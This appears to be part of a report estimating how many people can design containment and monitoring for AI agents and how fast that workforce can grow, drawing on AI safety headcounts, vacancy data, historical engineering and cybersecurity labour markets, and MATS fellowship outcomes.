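Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) gives the most detailed headcount. It estimates that 1,100 full-time equivalents (FTEs) worked on AI safety by September 2025, 600 of them on technical research and 500 on policy, advocacy and other non-technical work. McAleese's 2022 estimate was about 400, with 300 technical and 100 non-technical. For both estimates, McAleese listed every relevant organisation, examined team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published research, and then made an intuitive guess at how many FTEs each had.

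The implied yearly growth is:

*growth = (later count ÷ earlier count)<sup>1/years</sup> − 1*

Over three years this gives growth of 40% for all staff, 26% for technical staff and 71% for non-technical staff. The 40% is not a good guide to growth in containment work, because much of it comes from policy and advocacy.

McAleese's own fitted rates are lower, at 21% a year for technical FTEs, 24% for technical organisations and roughly 30% on the non-technical side. This is partly because the fit starts in 2010 and so includes a decade of slow growth. The rates are also affected by McAleese's assumption, made for lack of historical data, that every organisation has had its present size since it was founded. For example, Google DeepMind has 30 technical safety FTEs on the list, so the model also gives it 30 in 2010. A reader who remembered the field in 2015 objected that the number for that year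 was too high, and McAleese agreed.

This assumption makes a big difference even over the last three years. Counting the listed organisations that existed in 2022 at their 2025 sizes gives 386 technical FTEs for 2022, and growth of only 16% a year since then. McAleese suggested that it might be more realistic to assume each organisation started with one person and grew steadily. On that assumption, the same list gives about 160 FTEs in 2022 and growth of about 56% a year. McAleese's count at the time was 300, which is between the two estimates and makes 26% a year a sensible central figure. That could still be somewhat too high, because the 2025 list was more thorough and some of the apparent newcomers were probably already working in the field.

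### Who is missing from the count

Another reader noticed that McAleese's estimates for past years keep going up, and inferred that the true number of technical people today may be 50% to 100% higher than the current count of 600, or 900 to 1,200. McAleese's change of method also raised the older numbers, which weakens this inference, but there are other signs of an undercount.

The list includes only teams that work on safety full time, so it leaves out engineers who do it for part of the week. It has one research group in China, with ten people, and no Chinese AI company. It also omits Amazon and Microsoft, although Amazon's engineers built the Cedar permissions language and the PObserve log checker. McAleese was counting people in AI safety, so leaving out Amazon's engineers is reasonable. But it is a serious gap for containment, because a lot of the relevant skill belongs to people who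 would never describe their job as AI safety.

The count also includes many people who could not design containment. About a fifth of the technical FTEs are in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Other people in the count run training programmes or develop mathematical theories of agency.

A partial count from 2026 suggests that the AI companies' safety teams are much larger than McAleese thought. According to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, Olson's column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (2026) counted about 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4%. McAleese's lists from six months earlier have only 105 at the same companies. Hiring probably explains only a small part of that gap. Mentat notes that the column doesn't clearly define safety work and that its total combines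 about 200 people at OpenAI with a team of two or three at xAI.

Replacing the 105 in McAleese's total with Olson's figure gives about 1,370 people. There doesn't seem to be a full count for 2026. The nearest is 80,000 Hours' estimate, quoted in *What do I mean by AI Safety?*, that "a few thousand people" focus on the most important risks from artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do). This may well be right, but it is too vague to calculate a growth rate from.

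### What the rise in vacancies adds

Demand seems to have grown faster than any of these headcounts. LinkedIn reported in a press release on 1 October 2026 that AI safety roles had increased 91% in the past year. AI forensic analyst roles rose 169%, and demand for "forward-deployed" experts, who help customers put AI into use, rose 226%.

The 91% rise is hard to interpret without a starting number. An increase from 100 vacancies to 191 would hardly affect the labour market, but with an increase from 10,000 to 19,100, vacancies would far outnumber the people McAleese counted. LinkedIn also appears to define "AI safety" broadly. InternetUA's *Компанії різко нарощують найм фахівців із безпеки ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the announcement, described the category as running from technical researchers and risk engineers to policy specialists. Its examples of well-paid jobs included an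 Anthropic post paying up to $285,000. The post was for an analyst to enforce the company's usage rules in areas such as child safety, which is important work but does not require knowing how to build a sandbox.

A rise in vacancies can also exaggerate the rise in demand. If employers post the same number of adverts each month but take twice as long to fill each job, the number open on a given day roughly doubles. It isn't clear whether LinkedIn counted new adverts or open ones, so some of the 91% could reflect slower hiring. Slower hiring would still be a sign of shortage, but it would reflect difficulty filling jobs rather than growing demand.

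If vacancies did grow by 91% while the technical workforce grew by 26%, the number of vacancies per worker rose by about half. This is the best available evidence that supply has fallen behind, but it is weak because the figures cover different years and different jobs.

### A range for the pool

None of these sources counts the people who can design containment, but together they are enough for a rough estimate. The estimate depends mostly on how much relevant experience a person must already have to be included.

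The narrow estimate covers people who already work on limiting, monitoring or testing AI agents and could lead a whole design, including the monitor. McAleese's list has 11 FTEs in AI control (research on keeping a model safe even if it tries to misbehave), 21 in AI security and 4 who study how to monitor a model's written reasoning. It seems fair to include all 36. A further 100 work at three organisations that evaluate models. They know how to test a monitor, but many have probably never built a permission system, so the estimate includes half of them. It includes a third of Olson's 373, since company safety teams also do a lot of work on training and on misuse by customers.

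| Group | People | Share who could lead a design | Narrow estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control, security and monitoring groups | 36 | All | 36 |
| Evaluation organisations | 100 | Half | 50 |
| Safety staff at four AI companies | 373 | A third | 124 |
| Total | 509 | | 210 |

The half and the third are guesses. The total would be about 80 if only a tenth of the people in the two larger groups qualify, and about 500 if all of them do. Around 200 is a reasonable middle figure, but it treats each FTE as one person and leaves out anyone at a company or in a country that the two counts missed.

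The broad estimate also includes engineers who have never held an AI safety job but have enough experience of AI and security to start designing containment now. Using LinkedIn's data, the OECD found that 7 in every 1,000 LinkedIn members counted as AI engineering talent in 2024. LinkedIn has more than a billion members, so that is around 7 million people. If 1 in 100 of them has also worked in security, about 70,000 have some of both skills. If 1 in 10 of those has built limits or monitoring for a live system recently enough to do it again without retraining, the pool is about 7,000.

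Both fractions are again guesses, and the second could easily be wrong by a factor of three in either direction. The starting figure of 7 million also has problems. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns in *Identifying the AI Development Workforce* that existing measures of the AI workforce often combine jobs with very different skill requirements. Some of the 7 million presumably listed a few AI skills on their profile and have never trained or tested a model.

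The pool is probably somewhere between 200 and 7,000 people. Most of the difference comes from engineers in other jobs, many of them at companies that now want containment staff. In March, SANS Institute's chief AI officer found about 2,500 security adverts, not all of which involve containment. That is about 12 adverts per person if the pool is 200 people, but nearly three people per advert if it is 7,000.

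## How earlier markets adjusted: engineers in the 1950s and cybersecurity since 2010

Employers have also complained of shortages in American engineering in the 1950s and in cybersecurity since about 2010. Both are useful comparisons because there are records of what happened afterwards to pay, training and the number of workers.

### Did the United States run short of engineers?

After the Korean War began in 1950, the US government spent much more on weapons and research, and many people came to believe the country had too few engineers. In *Demand and Supply*, Blank and Stigler (1957) tested this belief by checking whether engineers' pay had risen faster than other people's.

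Between 1929 and 1954, engineers' salaries fell by about a third relative to the average earnings of all employees. This trend reversed briefly after 1950, and engineers' starting salaries rose 13% in a single year. But from 1950 to 1956, starting pay rose nearly as much for graduates in all fields (49.4%) as for engineers (51.5%).

Pay would be a poor guide to a shortage if engineers rarely changed jobs, or if a few big employers could hold salaries down. Blank and Stigler found little sign of either. At least a quarter of engineers changed industry between 1939 and 1946, and the largest private employer employed only about 2% of the profession. They concluded that there might have been temporary local shortages, but they found no evidence of a substantial general one.

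They also noticed that employers had options besides waiting for graduates. The number of graduates depended on what students had expected three or four years earlier, but companies could promote and train people without degrees much sooner. Each year's new engineers made up less than 5% of the profession, so an employer that got 5% more work from its existing engineers, perhaps by giving their routine tasks to technicians, gained more than a year's recruits would have added.

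Official forecasters underestimated these other routes. In 1949 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics predicted that the country would have 450,000 engineers in 1960, but by 1950 it already had about 475,000. According to Blank and Stigler, the bureau had assumed far too few entrants without engineering degrees and had ignored former engineers who came back. In *Recruitment of Foreigners in the Market for Computer Scientists*, Bound, Braga and colleagues likewise model three sources of computer scientists: new graduates, people in other technical jobs, and workers from abroad. A forecast of the number of containment designers that counted only graduates of AI safety courses would probably be too low, as the bureau's was.

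The engineering figures also suggest roughly how fast a large profession can grow. Blank and Stigler's counts imply growth of 4.9% a year between 1890 and 1950, and 7.4% a year in the fastest decade, 1900 to 1910. The central estimate for growth in technical AI safety staff is 26% a year, more than three times the rate in that decade. A field of a few hundred people can grow that fast by recruiting from much larger neighbouring fields, which engineering as a whole could not do.

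### Why a shortage can last for years

*Dynamic Shortages and Price Rises* (Arrow and Capron, 1959) gave another account of the market for engineers. In the usual textbook model, unfilled posts push pay up until the shortage disappears. But if demand keeps growing, the pay needed to fill every post keeps rising too, and actual pay may never catch up. Arrow and Capron called this a dynamic shortage.

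Arrow (1958), in *Price-Quantity Adjustments in Multiple Markets with Rising Demands*, worked out the mathematics for many connected markets, and the version for a single market is short. Suppose that at any given level of pay, employers want *g* more people each year. Each extra $1,000 of pay reduces the number they want by *b* and increases the number of people available by *d*. Employers raise pay each year by *k* for every unfilled post. If *X* is the number of unfilled posts, then:

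*yearly rise in pay = k × X*

*yearly change in X = g − (b + d) × yearly rise in pay = g − k(b + d)X*

At first *X* is small, so demand adds more unfilled posts than higher pay removes. As *X* grows, pay rises faster, until the two effects cancel. The change in *X* is then zero, which gives:

*X = g ÷ (k(b + d))*

Suppose demand grows by 200 posts a year, *b* is 8, *d* is 12, and *k* is $25. Then *k*(*b* + *d*) is 0.5 a year, and unfilled posts eventually settle at 200 ÷ 0.5 = 400. They reach 157 after one year, 253 after two and 346 after four.

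When 400 posts are unfilled, pay rises by $10,000 a year. Each year's rise leads employers to drop 80 posts they would otherwise have wanted and brings 120 more people into the field, which together offset the 200 new posts. The shortage therefore lasts as long as demand keeps growing, even though pay rises every year and people respond. Pay stays $20,000, or two years of rises, below the level that would fill every post.

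The parts of the model have different effects:

| | Unfilled posts | Pay rise a year | People added a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 400 | $10,000 | 120 |
| Employers raise pay twice as much for each unfilled post | 200 | $10,000 | 120 |
| Twice as many people respond to each $1,000 | 250 | $6,250 | 150 |

Employers who react faster to vacancies halve the number of unfilled posts, but the field doesn't grow any faster. Arrow proved more generally that the eventual rate at which pay rises does not depend on how quickly employers adjust it. For the field to grow faster, more people must be able and willing to move into it when pay rises. This is a reason to care more about retraining than recruitment methods, at least if the aim is a bigger pool of workers rather than fewer vacancies.

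In the model, the number of unfilled posts equals the yearly rise in pay divided by *k*, so Blank and Stigler's pay records could not settle the dispute on their own. If pay rises by $1,000 a year, there are 40 unfilled posts when *k* is $25 and 400 when *k* is $2.50. A modest rise in pay can therefore mean either a small shortage or a large one in which employers raise pay slowly.

Blank and Stigler rejected an argument made at the time, that employers might be slow to raise their offers to new graduates because they would then have to raise everyone else's pay too. They argued that the market already set the pay of experienced engineers, so a company would have to match it whatever it paid newcomers.

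The two sides disagreed less than this suggests. Blank and Stigler accepted that demand had outrun supply for a short time after 1950. Kuehn and Salzman, looking back on the debate, place Arrow and Capron among the economists who found little evidence of a classic shortage in the data. Arrow and Capron's model explains how a shortage can last, but *k* has to be measured to know whether a particular shortage is large.

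When demand stops growing, the shortage fades. In the example, unfilled posts would halve about every 17 months. Something like this seems to have happened to the engineers. The Soviet launch of Sputnik set off a new round of warnings, but less than a year later *How Real Is Our Shortage of Scientific Manpower?* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, September 1958) reported that a recession had reduced demand for graduates and that some engineers had lost their jobs.

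Two of the model's assumptions matter for containment. The first is that demand grows by the same number of posts each year. If that number instead rises by a fixed percentage each year, unfilled posts never level off and eventually grow at the same percentage. The second is that the single-market version leaves out related occupations. In Arrow's full model, a rise in demand for one kind of specialist draws people out of related jobs and usually raises pay there too. Companies that hire security engineers to contain agents would therefore make ordinary security engineers more expensive, including for hospitals and small businesses that have no agents.

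### Students who arrive too late

Arrow's model lets people enter a field as soon as pay rises. An engineering student takes about four years, and by then the job market may look quite different. The labour economist Richard Freeman described the result as a cobweb, in papers on physicists in 1975 and engineers in 1976. High pay attracts many students, who all graduate together and drive pay down. Low pay then discourages the next students, and a few years later there are too few graduates again. (The name comes from the path that pay and numbers trace on a supply and demand graph.)

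Suppose demand for new engineers jumps, and the market would now balance at 1,000 graduates a year, each paid $100,000. Only 600 people graduate that year, so their pay rises to $120,000. Each additional $1,000 of pay attracts 16 more students, who graduate four years later, and each additional graduate reduces starting pay by $50.

| Year | Graduates | Starting pay |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 600 | $120,000 |
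| 4 | 1,320 | $84,000 |
| 8 | 744 | $112,800 |
| 12 | 1,205 | $89,760 |

Each swing is 80% as large as the one before, because 16 × $50 is $800 for every $1,000. If students responded strongly enough to push that product above $1,000, the swings would grow.

The students in this example can all see that pay is high and that their classmates are choosing engineering for the same reason, but they still mistakenly expect to earn $120,000. If they anticipated the rush into engineering, about 1,000 of them would enrol, and the market would balance in year 4. The training delay would still cause four years of high pay, but there would be no glut afterwards.

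Real students seem to look ahead to some extent. In *The Engineering Labor Market*, Ryoo and Rosen (2004) built a model of career choice and compared it with US data on engineers. Enrolment was very sensitive to career prospects, and a version in which students partly forecast future demand fitted the data reasonably well. So a field that needs four years of training can avoid large cycles if students have something to base a forecast on. Looking ahead doesn't help much with a sudden change, such as a war or a run of public failures by AI agents.

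The length of the delay depends on more than how long a degree takes. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, expected shortages to be brief if students could switch subjects quickly. They expected longer shortages if students didn't know which fields were opening up, if switching fields required a lot of retraining, or if institutions kept pay from changing. The last condition applies particularly to government agencies.

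### What RAND predicted for cybersecurity

By 2014, warnings about a shortage of cybersecurity staff resembled the earlier ones about engineers. One adviser to the US Department of Homeland Security had warned of a shortage of 20,000 to 40,000 people for years to come. In *Hackers Wanted*, a study by the research organisation RAND, Libicki, Senty and Pollak (2014) examined whether the government should take drastic action and mostly thought it should not.

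RAND traced the rise in demand for cybersecurity workers to 2007, when Russian hackers attacked Estonia and reports emerged of Chinese intrusions into US defence networks. Pay rose quickly because more people could not be trained quickly. RAND expected higher pay to attract newcomers over time, after which pay would rise more slowly or fall, though not back to its 2007 level. If employers hired cautiously, newcomers might arrive before pay reached a sharp peak.

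The average US and Canadian computer science department had about 400 students at the height of the dot-com boom, 200 in 2007 and 300 in 2012. Graduate numbers followed about two years behind, peaking at around 20,000 a year between 2001 and 2003, falling below 10,000 in 2009 and then recovering. This looks much like a cobweb cycle, though the boom and the crash were also changes in demand that few students could have foreseen. The crash left universities with spare capacity, and the universities RAND interviewed had no trouble finding teachers for new security courses. AI safety training may not have this advantage, because the field is new and has few experienced people to teach it.

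RAND found that the shortage was mainly among the top 1% to 5% of cybersecurity workers, who could detect a skilled intruder or find an unknown flaw in software. They could earn more than $200,000 to $250,000 a year. Most were in their thirties rather than their twenties, because the best-paid jobs also required management or marketing skills. Large organisations responded by looking for curious people among their own staff and training them, which took up to three years at the National Security Agency. Small organisations were reluctant to do this because newly trained employees could leave for better offers.

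Libicki and colleagues estimated that drastic steps taken in 2014 would take five to ten years to produce results. By then, better technology might have reduced the need, leaving the country with too many narrowly skilled people. They were also among the few to suggest reducing demand directly, by designing computers that need less defending. A containment designer can similarly reduce demand on a small scale by cutting a monitor's false alarms, so that fewer reviewers are needed.

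### What has happened since

RAND was broadly right that the market would produce many more people. ISC2, a membership organisation for cybersecurity professionals, estimated the world's active workforce at 5.5 million in 2024. The workforce grew 8.7% in 2023 but only 0.1% in 2024, according to ASIS International's *Cyber Practitioners Look to Become More Strategic, Build Non-Technical Skill Sets*. The 2023 rate is close to the rate in engineering's best decade. The 2024 slowdown is hard to blame on training, because courses were still producing graduates but employers had stopped adding jobs.

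US job adverts have also fallen. CyberSN's *Cybersecurity Jobs Report, 2026 through September* (2026), from a staffing company, counts them for the first nine months of each year:

| January to September | US cybersecurity adverts |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 273,498 |
| 2024 | 244,911 |
| 2025 | 320,210 |
| 2026 | 235,786 |

Zorz (2026), in *The cyber talent shortage?*, contrasted this four-year low with the industry's usual complaints of a talent shortage. The 26% drop from 2025 is partly due to an unusually high 2025, and 2026 is only 4% below 2024. Still, these figures are hard to reconcile with a general shortage that keeps getting worse.

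The shortage of senior people has lasted longer. Twelve years after *Hackers Wanted*, the SANS survey of 947 respondents found that employers still had the most trouble filling expert and senior posts. RAND had allowed five to ten years for training programmes to produce results, but it assumed no further rise in demand, and demand did rise again in several years. The continued shortage therefore doesn't refute RAND's account. The account is hard to test, though, because any vacancies that persist can be attributed to growing demand.

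Newcomers may also have trouble getting the experience that senior posts require. In CyberSN's data for 2026, only 9.5% of adverts were for entry-level posts. The share was 24.1% in governance, risk and compliance, but 7.3% in defence, the largest category.

The evidence on pay is thinner. ITPro's average of about $185,000 for AI security engineers in 2026 is below what RAND's top tier could earn in 2014, even before adjusting for the rise of more than a third in general prices since then. Because this compares an average with an elite, it can't reliably show how pay has changed. It does suggest that employers have not bid up pay across AI security to extraordinary levels.

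Evidence of rising demand for AI skills is also mixed. Infosecurity Magazine reported that the share of G7 cyber security job adverts requiring them had doubled in a year. CyberSN found that 14.6% of US adverts mentioned AI in the first nine months of 2026, slightly less than a year earlier. Since there were also fewer adverts, the number mentioning AI fell from roughly 48,000 to 34,000. The share did reach 20% in September, so demand may have picked up after the summer's incidents. The two sources cover different countries and use different definitions, and neither measures demand for containment skills separately.

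### Why a survey "gap" is not a count of vacancies

The best-known measure of the shortage rose while job adverts fell. Security Magazine reported a global workforce gap of 2.9 million people in 2018, and Security Management's *Mind the Gaps* reported 4.8 million in 2024. Both figures are ISC2's estimates of how many more professionals organisations need, whether or not they can afford to hire them.

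A hypothetical security team shows the difference. Its manager has ten people, believes the company needs 15, and has money for 11. The gap is five, but there is only one vacancy. The company then cuts the budget to eight posts and lays off two people, which leaves no vacancies and a gap of seven. Layoffs widen this kind of gap, but they also make it easier for other companies to hire experienced people.

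Something similar seems to have happened worldwide in 2024. ISC2 estimated that 9.5 million professionals were needed in 2023, and its 2024 estimates add up to 10.3 million, while the workforce hardly grew. In ISC2's *Global Cybersecurity Workforce Prepares for an AI-Driven World* (2024), 67% of respondents reported a staff shortage, 37% budget cuts and 25% layoffs. Employers were not trying to fill the whole gap of 4.8 million, which would have meant nearly one vacancy for every person already working in the field.

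The gap can still be informative. It is close to one meaning of shortage, that society has fewer workers than it would like, and security staff are well placed to see what their employers neglect. But they also have reasons to want larger teams, and ISC2 sells certifications to people entering the profession. The gap is reasonable evidence that many security teams feel overstretched, but not a sound basis for deciding how many training places to create.

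Adverts need some care as well, because the number of posts open at any time also depends on how long each one takes to fill:

*open vacancies = new adverts a month × months to fill each post*

CyberSN's figures for 2026 come to about 26,000 US job adverts a month. Assuming one post per advert, about 52,000 posts are open at any time if each takes two months to fill, and about 157,000 if each takes six. Even if the United States had only a tenth of the world's vacancies, the higher figure would imply about 1.6 million worldwide, a third of the 4.8 million gap.

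ISC2 has since put more emphasis on skills. ISC2 (2025) surveyed 16,029 professionals and found that budget cuts and layoffs had each fallen by one percentage point, to 36% and 24%. It also found that 48% of respondents were exhausted by trying to keep up to date. The newest edition, which ISC2 (2026) released on 9 December 2026, presents AI as a source of both uncertainty and opportunity for the workforce. If existing staff lack particular skills, a count of missing people can be badly misleading, because a company could close the gap without hiring anyone, and even a lot of hiring might not close it.

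### When the skill changes before training ends

A student who began an engineering degree in 1950 could expect most of it to be useful in 1954, but someone who starts learning to contain AI agents in 2026 can't be as sure about 2030. Operating systems, access control and logic will probably still matter, though the ways agents fail and the tools for monitoring them may have changed several times.

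If half of what a course teaches about current agents goes out of date each year, material taught three years before graduation keeps only an eighth of its value by graduation, while material taught three months before keeps 84%. This favors teaching the lasting subjects first and the current ones as late as possible, or teaching the current ones at work. Practitioners seem to agree that the lasting subjects still matter. In an ISC2 (2026) survey of 856 professionals, published in July, 62% did not believe AI had reduced the need for foundational security skills, and 26% believed it had.

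RAND made a related objection to an intensive two-year college course in cybersecurity. It argued that the course would produce narrowly trained people who would be hard to employ once the work changed, as RAND was confident it would. The same problem affects certificates. In July 2026, ISC2 was still asking professionals what a new AI security certification should cover (Dubie, 2026, *ISC2 seeks input from IT pros for AI security certification*). By the time an organisation has agreed on the contents, written the exam and certified its first few thousand people, employers may need something else.

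Rapid change also makes it harder for students to look ahead in the way Ryoo and Rosen described, because they would have to predict both how many people employers will want and what those people will need to know. If students get the number right but the knowledge wrong, employers could have too many applicants who understand the agents of 2026 and too few who understand those of 2030. The cobweb model can't represent this mismatch because all engineers in it are interchangeable.

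The pool also shrinks when people's skills go out of date. Suppose 200 people can design containment, and each year a fifth of them fail to keep up. The pool loses 40 people, even if none of them changes jobs. To grow by 26% in a year, the field then needs 92 entrants instead of 52. Helping those 40 people stay current adds as much to next year's pool as training 40 newcomers, and presumably takes much less time.

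In Arrow's model, the growth of the field depended on how many people could respond to higher pay. Because containment skills change so quickly, most of those who respond fast will have to be people who already have the foundations and need to learn only the current techniques. Security engineers could probably learn to restrict an agent's permissions within months. Senior people who can lead a whole design are likely to remain scarce for years, as they have in cybersecurity, unless employers find a quicker way to give beginners supervised experience.

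## MATS and other fellowships: how fast newcomers can be trained

Fellowships try to give beginners supervised experience quickly. For a few months, newcomers receive a stipend and work on an AI safety project under someone already working in the field. These programs clearly produce graduates fast, but it is much harder to find out how many of them would have joined the field anyway and how soon they can train others.

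### How MATS selects and trains its fellows

MATS is a non-profit that runs fellowships in Berkeley and London. cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026), a directory of ways into the field, calls it the largest and best-known technical AI safety programme. Many fellows are early in their careers. In winter 2023–24, 48% of the 63 fellows were still studying for a degree and 10% had a PhD.

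MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* follows the 2,203 people who applied for summer 2026. An AI model removed those who clearly fell short, which left 1,991. AI grading of their research and technical skills then cut the pool to 804 people, who chose the mentors they wanted to work with. Mentors interviewed or tested 519 of them and ranked 189. Of those ranked, 126 received offers (5.7% of all applicants) and 63 went on a waiting list.

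MATS fellows spend 10 to 12 weeks on a research project. A mentor supervises the research, and MATS provides a research manager, housing and meals. Some fellows continue for another 6 to 12 months, so the training lasts at most about 15 months.

For summer 2027, MATS offers each fellow a $19,200 stipend and $24,000 of computing, a total of $43,200 before housing, food, travel and staff. Mentors volunteer, so the programme's accounts don't include their time, which may be its scarcest input.

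MATS's *Summer 2022* cohort, its first full-scale one, had 31 fellows and 7 mentors. MATS's *Summer 2026* cohort was the largest so far.

| Cohort | Fellows | Mentors | Fellows per mentor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2022 | 31 | 7 | 4.4 |
| Winter 2023–24 | 63 | 20 | 3.2 |
| Winter 2024–25 | 77 | 38 | 2.0 |
| Summer 2025 | 98 | 57 | 1.7 |
| Summer 2026 | 120 | 100 | 1.2 |

The summer cohort grew by about 40% a year, and MATS added an autumn cohort in 2026 as part of a move to three fellowships a year. The number of mentors grew much faster, nearly doubling every year. Most mentors have a full-time job elsewhere, so a hundred of them may provide far less supervision than a hundred full-time mentors would.

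MATS's growth doesn't seem to have lowered the standard of its fellows. MATS (2026) found in its own selection data that mentors' average rating of their fellows stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 in the four cohorts from summer 2024 to winter 2025–26. Mentors choose their own fellows and may rate them generously, but presumably they were equally generous with each cohort.

### How many stay, and how many would have come anyway

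*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (Żurek, 2026), a review of what organisations have published about hiring, cites MATS's report that 80% of its pre-2025 alumni went on to work in AI safety and 10% founded an organisation in the field. MATS's website now gives 75% for everyone who took part before 2026. The lower figure could mean that recent fellows are still looking for work, or that more graduates are competing for the same jobs.

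Other fellowships may do about as well. In *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Clay examined the profiles of 647 people from nine fellowships and estimated that about 80% still worked in AI safety. Clay made the estimate quickly, without a formal definition of AI safety work, and it covers only people who listed their fellowship on LinkedIn. People who left the field are presumably less likely to list it.

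Shorter programmes are harder to judge. ARENA teaches engineers the technical basics of AI safety research in four to five weeks, about 30 at a time, and covers all their costs. BlueDot Impact runs introductory courses, including a free 30-hour one. BlueDot says that 25% of its graduates find "impactful roles" within six months, but *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (Thomas-Walters, 2026) found no definition of such a role and no statement of how many graduates the figure is based on. Thomas-Walters considered ARENA's reports more careful, with more modest figures and an account of their limitations.

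A course with a lower placement rate than MATS can still lead more people to relevant work. If 1,000 people took a short course and 25% found relevant work, that would be 250 people, compared with 90 from a MATS cohort of 120 at 75%. The programmes' results also overlap, because an engineer who attends ARENA, then MATS, and then gets a job can be counted in both.

None of these percentages measures how many people a programme added to the field. Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist, audited 17 programmes and found that none had published a comparison with similar people who did not take part. A placement counts as growth only if the person would not have entered the field otherwise and the employer would not have filled the job with someone equally good.

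Suppose 75 out of 100 fellows now work in AI safety. If 50 of them would have found such work anyway, the fellowship brought in 25 people. If employers would otherwise have hired equally good newcomers for 10 of those 25 jobs, the field grew by only 15. At $43,200 per fellow, a program reporting this 75% success rate would have spent $57,600 for each fellow now working in the field, but $288,000 for each person it added.

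Many MATS fellows may have entered the field without the programme. In one of its surveys, 30% of alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend, and people that keen have probably looked for other ways in. Ryan Kidd of MATS replied to Thomas-Walters that the programme mainly aims to get people into the field as fast as possible, so it picks the strongest applicants. In the same exchange, Kidd cited an earlier survey in which 10% of alumni said MATS had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and 14% by one to six months. Getting people started sooner helps, but less than adding someone who would never have entered the field.

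Fellowships give fellows evidence of their ability as well as new skills. When MATS asked alumni in 2025 what had helped them, they most often cited better research or technical skills (32 mentions), but also a stronger résumé (30), professional connections (24) and a mentor's reference (21). Fellowships also screen candidates for employers, which can fill jobs faster even if the number of capable people doesn't change.

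Thomas-Walters suggests comparing applicants who were just above and just below the cut-off, 18 months after the decision. For MATS, the 63 people on the summer 2026 waiting list could serve as the group just below, but the comparison would be rough. If 75% of those with offers and 60% of those on the waiting list ended up in the field, the margin of error on the 15-point difference would be about plus or minus 14 points. Several programmes would have to combine their data to get a clear answer.

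One programme organiser objected that borderline applicants are the wrong people to study, because the best three in a class may achieve more than the other 12 combined. For example, Marius Hobbhahn credits MATS with the existence of Apollo Research, a safety organisation that now employs others. Thomas-Walters answered that these people are the most likely to have succeeded without the fellowship. This seems right on average, but a single organisation that would not otherwise exist could outweigh many ordinary placements.

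### Thousands of graduates and too few supervisors

Żurek expects 2,000 to 2,500 people to graduate from research fellowships in 2026. But many programmes accept fewer than 3% of applicants. The estimates cleverhack quotes range from 1.6% for Anthropic's fellowship to about 20% for part-time remote programmes, with selective full-time programmes at 3% to 10%.

These numbers are hard to reconcile with the reported success rates. Clay found that 11% of alumni later did another fellowship, so 2,000 graduations might be about 1,800 people. If 80% of them stayed in the field, it would gain about 1,400 workers in one year, more than the 1,100 full-time equivalents that McAleese counted in the whole field in 2025. Unless that count was far too low, most fellowships must place a much smaller share of their graduates than MATS does. Żurek also expects lower rates from short and remote programmes.

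The supply of beginners doesn't seem to be the main limit. In interviews in late 2025, MATS asked 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders what the main limit was, and they described a shortage of senior people who could supervise others. A senior researcher can mentor only a few juniors before the quality of supervision drops, even when there is money to hire more. Organisations therefore look for people who can work with little supervision, which beginners can't do.

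Employers also have trouble identifying researchers who can work independently, because a three-month project is often too short to distinguish them from those who do well only with close guidance. Employers rely most on their own experience of working with a candidate or on a reference from someone whose judgement they know. As one put it, "every professor says their students are brilliant." A fellowship gives its graduates a reference that employers trust, but someone from an ordinary security job has to get such a reference some other way.

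MATS acknowledges that the interviews were a collection of impressions, and it has an interest in the finding that mentored programmes matter. Other sources point in the same direction. BlueDot Impact's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* found that employers mainly wanted people who could lead work independently. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that the company was hiring a smaller share of junior technical staff as it used more AI agents.

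MATS's records are harder to reconcile with a general shortage of mentors. For winter 2024–25, 87 people applied to mentor. Together they wanted 223 fellows, but MATS planned to accept only 80. A panel of 12 advisers rated the prospective mentors, and MATS generally accepted those who scored at least 7 out of 10. For summer 2025, 115 people applied to mentor and 57 did.

Kidd says that strong mentors are much rarer than strong fellows, which can be true even if plenty of people volunteer to mentor. Some accepted mentors also took fewer fellows than MATS offered them, and the winter cohort ended with 77 fellows instead of 80. But nobody has published evidence on how the rejected mentors would have done. If many would have been adequate, the shortage results partly from the standard that MATS sets.

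### How fast mentors can produce more mentors

If supervision is the limit, the field's long-run growth depends on how many mentors each mentor produces and how long this takes. Let *M*(*t*) be the number of mentors at time *t*. Each mentor produces *c* future mentors a year, and a newcomer needs *T* years to become one. The mentors who start now therefore began training *T* years ago, when there were fewer people to train them:

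*yearly increase in M(t) = c × M(t − T)*

Suppose the number settles into steady growth at a rate *r*, so that *M*(*t*) is proportional to exp(*rt*), where exp(*x*) means about 2.718 to the power *x*. Putting this into both sides and cancelling exp(*rt*) gives:

*r = c·exp(−rT)*

The last factor is the number of mentors *T* years ago as a share of the number now. This share is smaller in a fast-growing field, so the delay slows such a field more.

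Suppose a mentor trains two fellows a year, 75% of them stay in the field, and 16% of those who stay eventually become mentors. Then *c* is 2 × 0.75 × 0.16 = 0.24. These inputs are illustrative, though the 75% matches MATS's reported rate. The 16% is a guess, because no programme seems to publish how many of its alumni become mentors.

| New mentors per mentor per year (*c*) | Years to become a mentor (*T*) | Growth rate (*r*) | Mentors after five years, from 100 |
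|---|---|---|---|
| 0.24 | 3 | 15% | 214 |
| 0.24 | 1 | 20% | 268 |
| 0.48 | 3 | 24% | 326 |
| 0.48 | 1 | 34% | 551 |

(These are continuous rates. A rate of 15% is about 16% from one year to the next, and 24% is about 27%.)

When *c* is 0.24, cutting the time newcomers take to become mentors from three years to one raises growth by only five percentage points. Even if they could become mentors instantly, growth could not exceed *c*, or 24%. Doubling the number of new mentors while keeping the three-year delay has almost the same effect as removing the delay. At values like these, how many fellows ever become mentors affects growth more than how quickly they do.

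The central estimate of past growth in technical AI safety staff was 26% a year. For the number of mentors to grow as fast, given a three-year delay, *c* has to be about 0.46, which means each mentor produces a new one roughly every two years. In the example above, 31% of the fellows who stay would have to become mentors, instead of 16%.

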